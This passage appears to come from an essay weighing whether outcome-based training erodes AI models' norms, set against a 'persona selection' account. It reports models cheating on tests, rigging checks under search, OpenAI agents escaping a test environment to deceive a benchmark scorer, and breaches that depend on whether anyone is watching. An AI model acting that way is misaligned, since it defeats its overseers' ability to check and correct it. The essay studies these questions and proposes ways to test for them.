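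On this view, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. In the strictest version, training works like updating a probability. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that the Assistant is a conscientious programmer and 1% sure that it is a malicious one. A malicious programmer might slip a security flaw into code half the time, and a conscientious one 0.5% of the time. One example of flawed code then raises the probability of malice to about 50%, and a second raises it to 99%.

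Marks and colleagues argue that training on insecure code leads to wider misconduct because a malicious programmer is more likely than a well-meaning one to write such code unasked. If the user had asked for flawed code to teach a class, both would probably have written it, so the example would not indicate which kind of programmer wrote it. They argue that inoculation prompting limits the misconduct for the same reason, since the prompt requests the flawed code during training.

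They also point to behaviour that no developer would have rewarded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when asked why humans crave sugar. OpenAI's o3 sometimes reported that it had run code on its own MacBook. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example in stories about dangerous AI. These details are much easier to explain as borrowed from human text than as products of reward.

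Other evidence comes from interpretability research, which studies the activity inside a model. According to Marks and colleagues, Wang and colleagues (2025) found an internal feature that strongly controlled misconduct in versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned. The same feature was active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in models' internal activity that tracks how much a model is behaving as an assistant. Base models already have this direction, and in them it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Minder and colleagues (2025) found that features that exist only after post-training made up less than 1% of the total.

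Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may be biased, since features learned from human text may be easier for people to interpret than new ones. They also report that the Assistant's preferences affected text written in the user's voice, which is hard to explain if the model is only simulating characters. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue, rather than answer, a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose the task. Heads meant an easy probability question, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, whereas its base model showed no such preference across 50 versions of the test.

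A human-like character is not necessarily good. Human writing includes many cheats and tyrants, and Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour in AI to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment. Their account therefore predicts that models will keep human-like motives, but this protects norms only if training keeps selecting a character who follows them.

They are unsure whether the account will hold as post-training grows. Networks that learn chess or Go from reward alone pursue a goal without simulating anyone, so reward can create aims that belong to no character. A language model might also develop something in between, where it simulates characters but the model as a whole pursues a separate goal. For example, if developers rewarded it for keeping users engaged, it could learn to switch between characters until one held the user's attention, even if none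 of the characters cared about engagement.

Marks and colleagues say their account didn't seem to become a worse guide to behaviour when developers substantially scaled up post-training in 2025. This is an informal impression from people who build one family of models. They find it plausible that the account will remain useful, but also that it won't.

### Proofs beyond the human record

Byrnes wrote that language models relying on imitation would never work things out far beyond the data people created. Later that year, AI systems proved theorems that people had failed to prove for decades.

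On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The theorem is that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers, grows faster than any polynomial in the grid's size, which isn't true of the closely related determinant. A Chinese news report, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), adds that an internal research version of Claude found Anthropic's proof, and cites the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur's view that the advance went far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques.

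Some of the new mathematics is also unlike what people write. In October, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, called the proof's central construction "alien craziness". The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude then proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, estimates that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*.

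These results make it hard to argue that language models stay close to what people already know. Byrnes could answer that his standard is higher, since proving one theorem is a much smaller achievement than developing new fields over centuries in a sealed box. That is fair, but a model that invents new constructions for famous problems has made some progress towards that standard.

The proofs are weaker evidence against his claim that such progress requires search. He thinks the models in the box would need a reliable way to decide which ideas to keep, and a program that checks proofs provides one. If search produced these results, they fit the case he describes in which developers take language models further by adding search, and he expects the models themselves to become ruthless in that case.

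However, the search may have taken place outside the model's weights. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and a base model gets each one right half of the time. Its chance of writing the whole proof in one go is about 1 in 10³⁰¹. If a program accepts or rejects each step, the model needs only about 2,000 attempts at single steps. A model can therefore reach results that it would almost never produce unaided, with no further training to dilute what it learned from people.

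Search of this kind can still select for cheating without changing the model's own habits. If 1% of a model's attempts rig the test and none of the honest ones pass, a program that keeps only passing attempts will return only rigged ones. Developers who rely on such search need to check what the whole system delivers, as well as how the model behaves in a single attempt.

### Whether these systems lost norms on the way

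A proof doesn't show how its author treats people. Formal mathematics also puts little pressure on norms, because the checking program accepts only valid steps, so cheating is not rewarded unless the program has a bug. Williams reports that independent mathematicians guarded against bugs by running several checkers on the Riemann proof. Byrnes himself is content for ruthless AI to play chess or design chips. The narrow claim that norms weaken where breaking them is rewarded also predicts no loss of norms in formal mathematics.

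The pressure would return if people applied the same methods to work that is harder to check. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects these methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including AI research. The norms most at risk would be those the tests leave out, such as telling a colleague how one really got a result.

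Evidence on conduct comes mostly from other models by the same companies. In Gray Swan's tests, the most capable public models from OpenAI and Anthropic were among those that cheated least. This is evidence against the idea that models become generally ruthless as outcome training makes them more capable, unless their cheating has only become harder to detect. The escape of OpenAI agents from their test environment in July is evidence for that idea. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) says people had agreed in advance that such escapes and the solving of great mathematical problems would be warning signs, and that both have now happened.

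The two appeared together, but that doesn't show that one caused the other. The escaped agents were trying to deceive a benchmark's scorer, so their behaviour fits the narrow claim at least as well as it fits a general loss of restraint.

### What each view predicts

Byrnes names three findings that would confuse him, though he says being confused is weaker than changing his mind. He would definitely be confused if a company skipped human text, trained a model by reward from a random start, and the model wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if a model remained decent after so much outcome training that its reasoning no longer resembled any language. He might be confused if trained models produced results that a base model, even with the cleverest sampling, had less than a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing.

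The last of these sets a very high bar. Training that makes a one-in-a-thousand answer nearly certain has halved the possibilities about ten times, while narrowing them by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰ would take about 332 halvings. The 2026 proofs don't clearly meet that bar, because step-by-step checking counts as clever sampling.

The persona selection model has little bearing on an AI that never learned from people, because that AI would have no human characters to draw on. For AIs that did learn from people, the two views differ on several points.

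| Situation | Byrnes's argument | Persona selection model |
|---|---|---|
| Much more outcome training on tasks without loopholes | Restraint fades as search replaces imitation | The character stays much the same |
| Training that rewards cheating | The model cheats wherever it pays and detection is unlikely | Misconduct also appears where it gains nothing |
| The model is sure that nobody is watching | It breaks any norm that costs it something | It acts in character |

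The second row favours the persona selection model for now. Models that learned to write insecure code also praised Nazis, which brought them no reward and would have exposed a calculating schemer. Byrnes can accept this because he thinks today's models still rely mainly on imitation. But his argument implies that more outcome training should lead to fewer norm violations that gain nothing and more that increase reward and are well hidden.

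A developer could look for that change by testing one model at many points during a long training run. Each test would give the model a chance to break a norm, varying whether breaking it would bring a benefit and whether there were signs of monitoring. If Byrnes is right, the model's breaches should depend increasingly on the benefit and the chance of detection. If the Assistant's character still governs the model, they should depend mainly on what that character would do. Based on Leibo and colleagues' account, the developer could also compare a model whose breaches keep meeting disapproval during the run with one whose breaches draw none.
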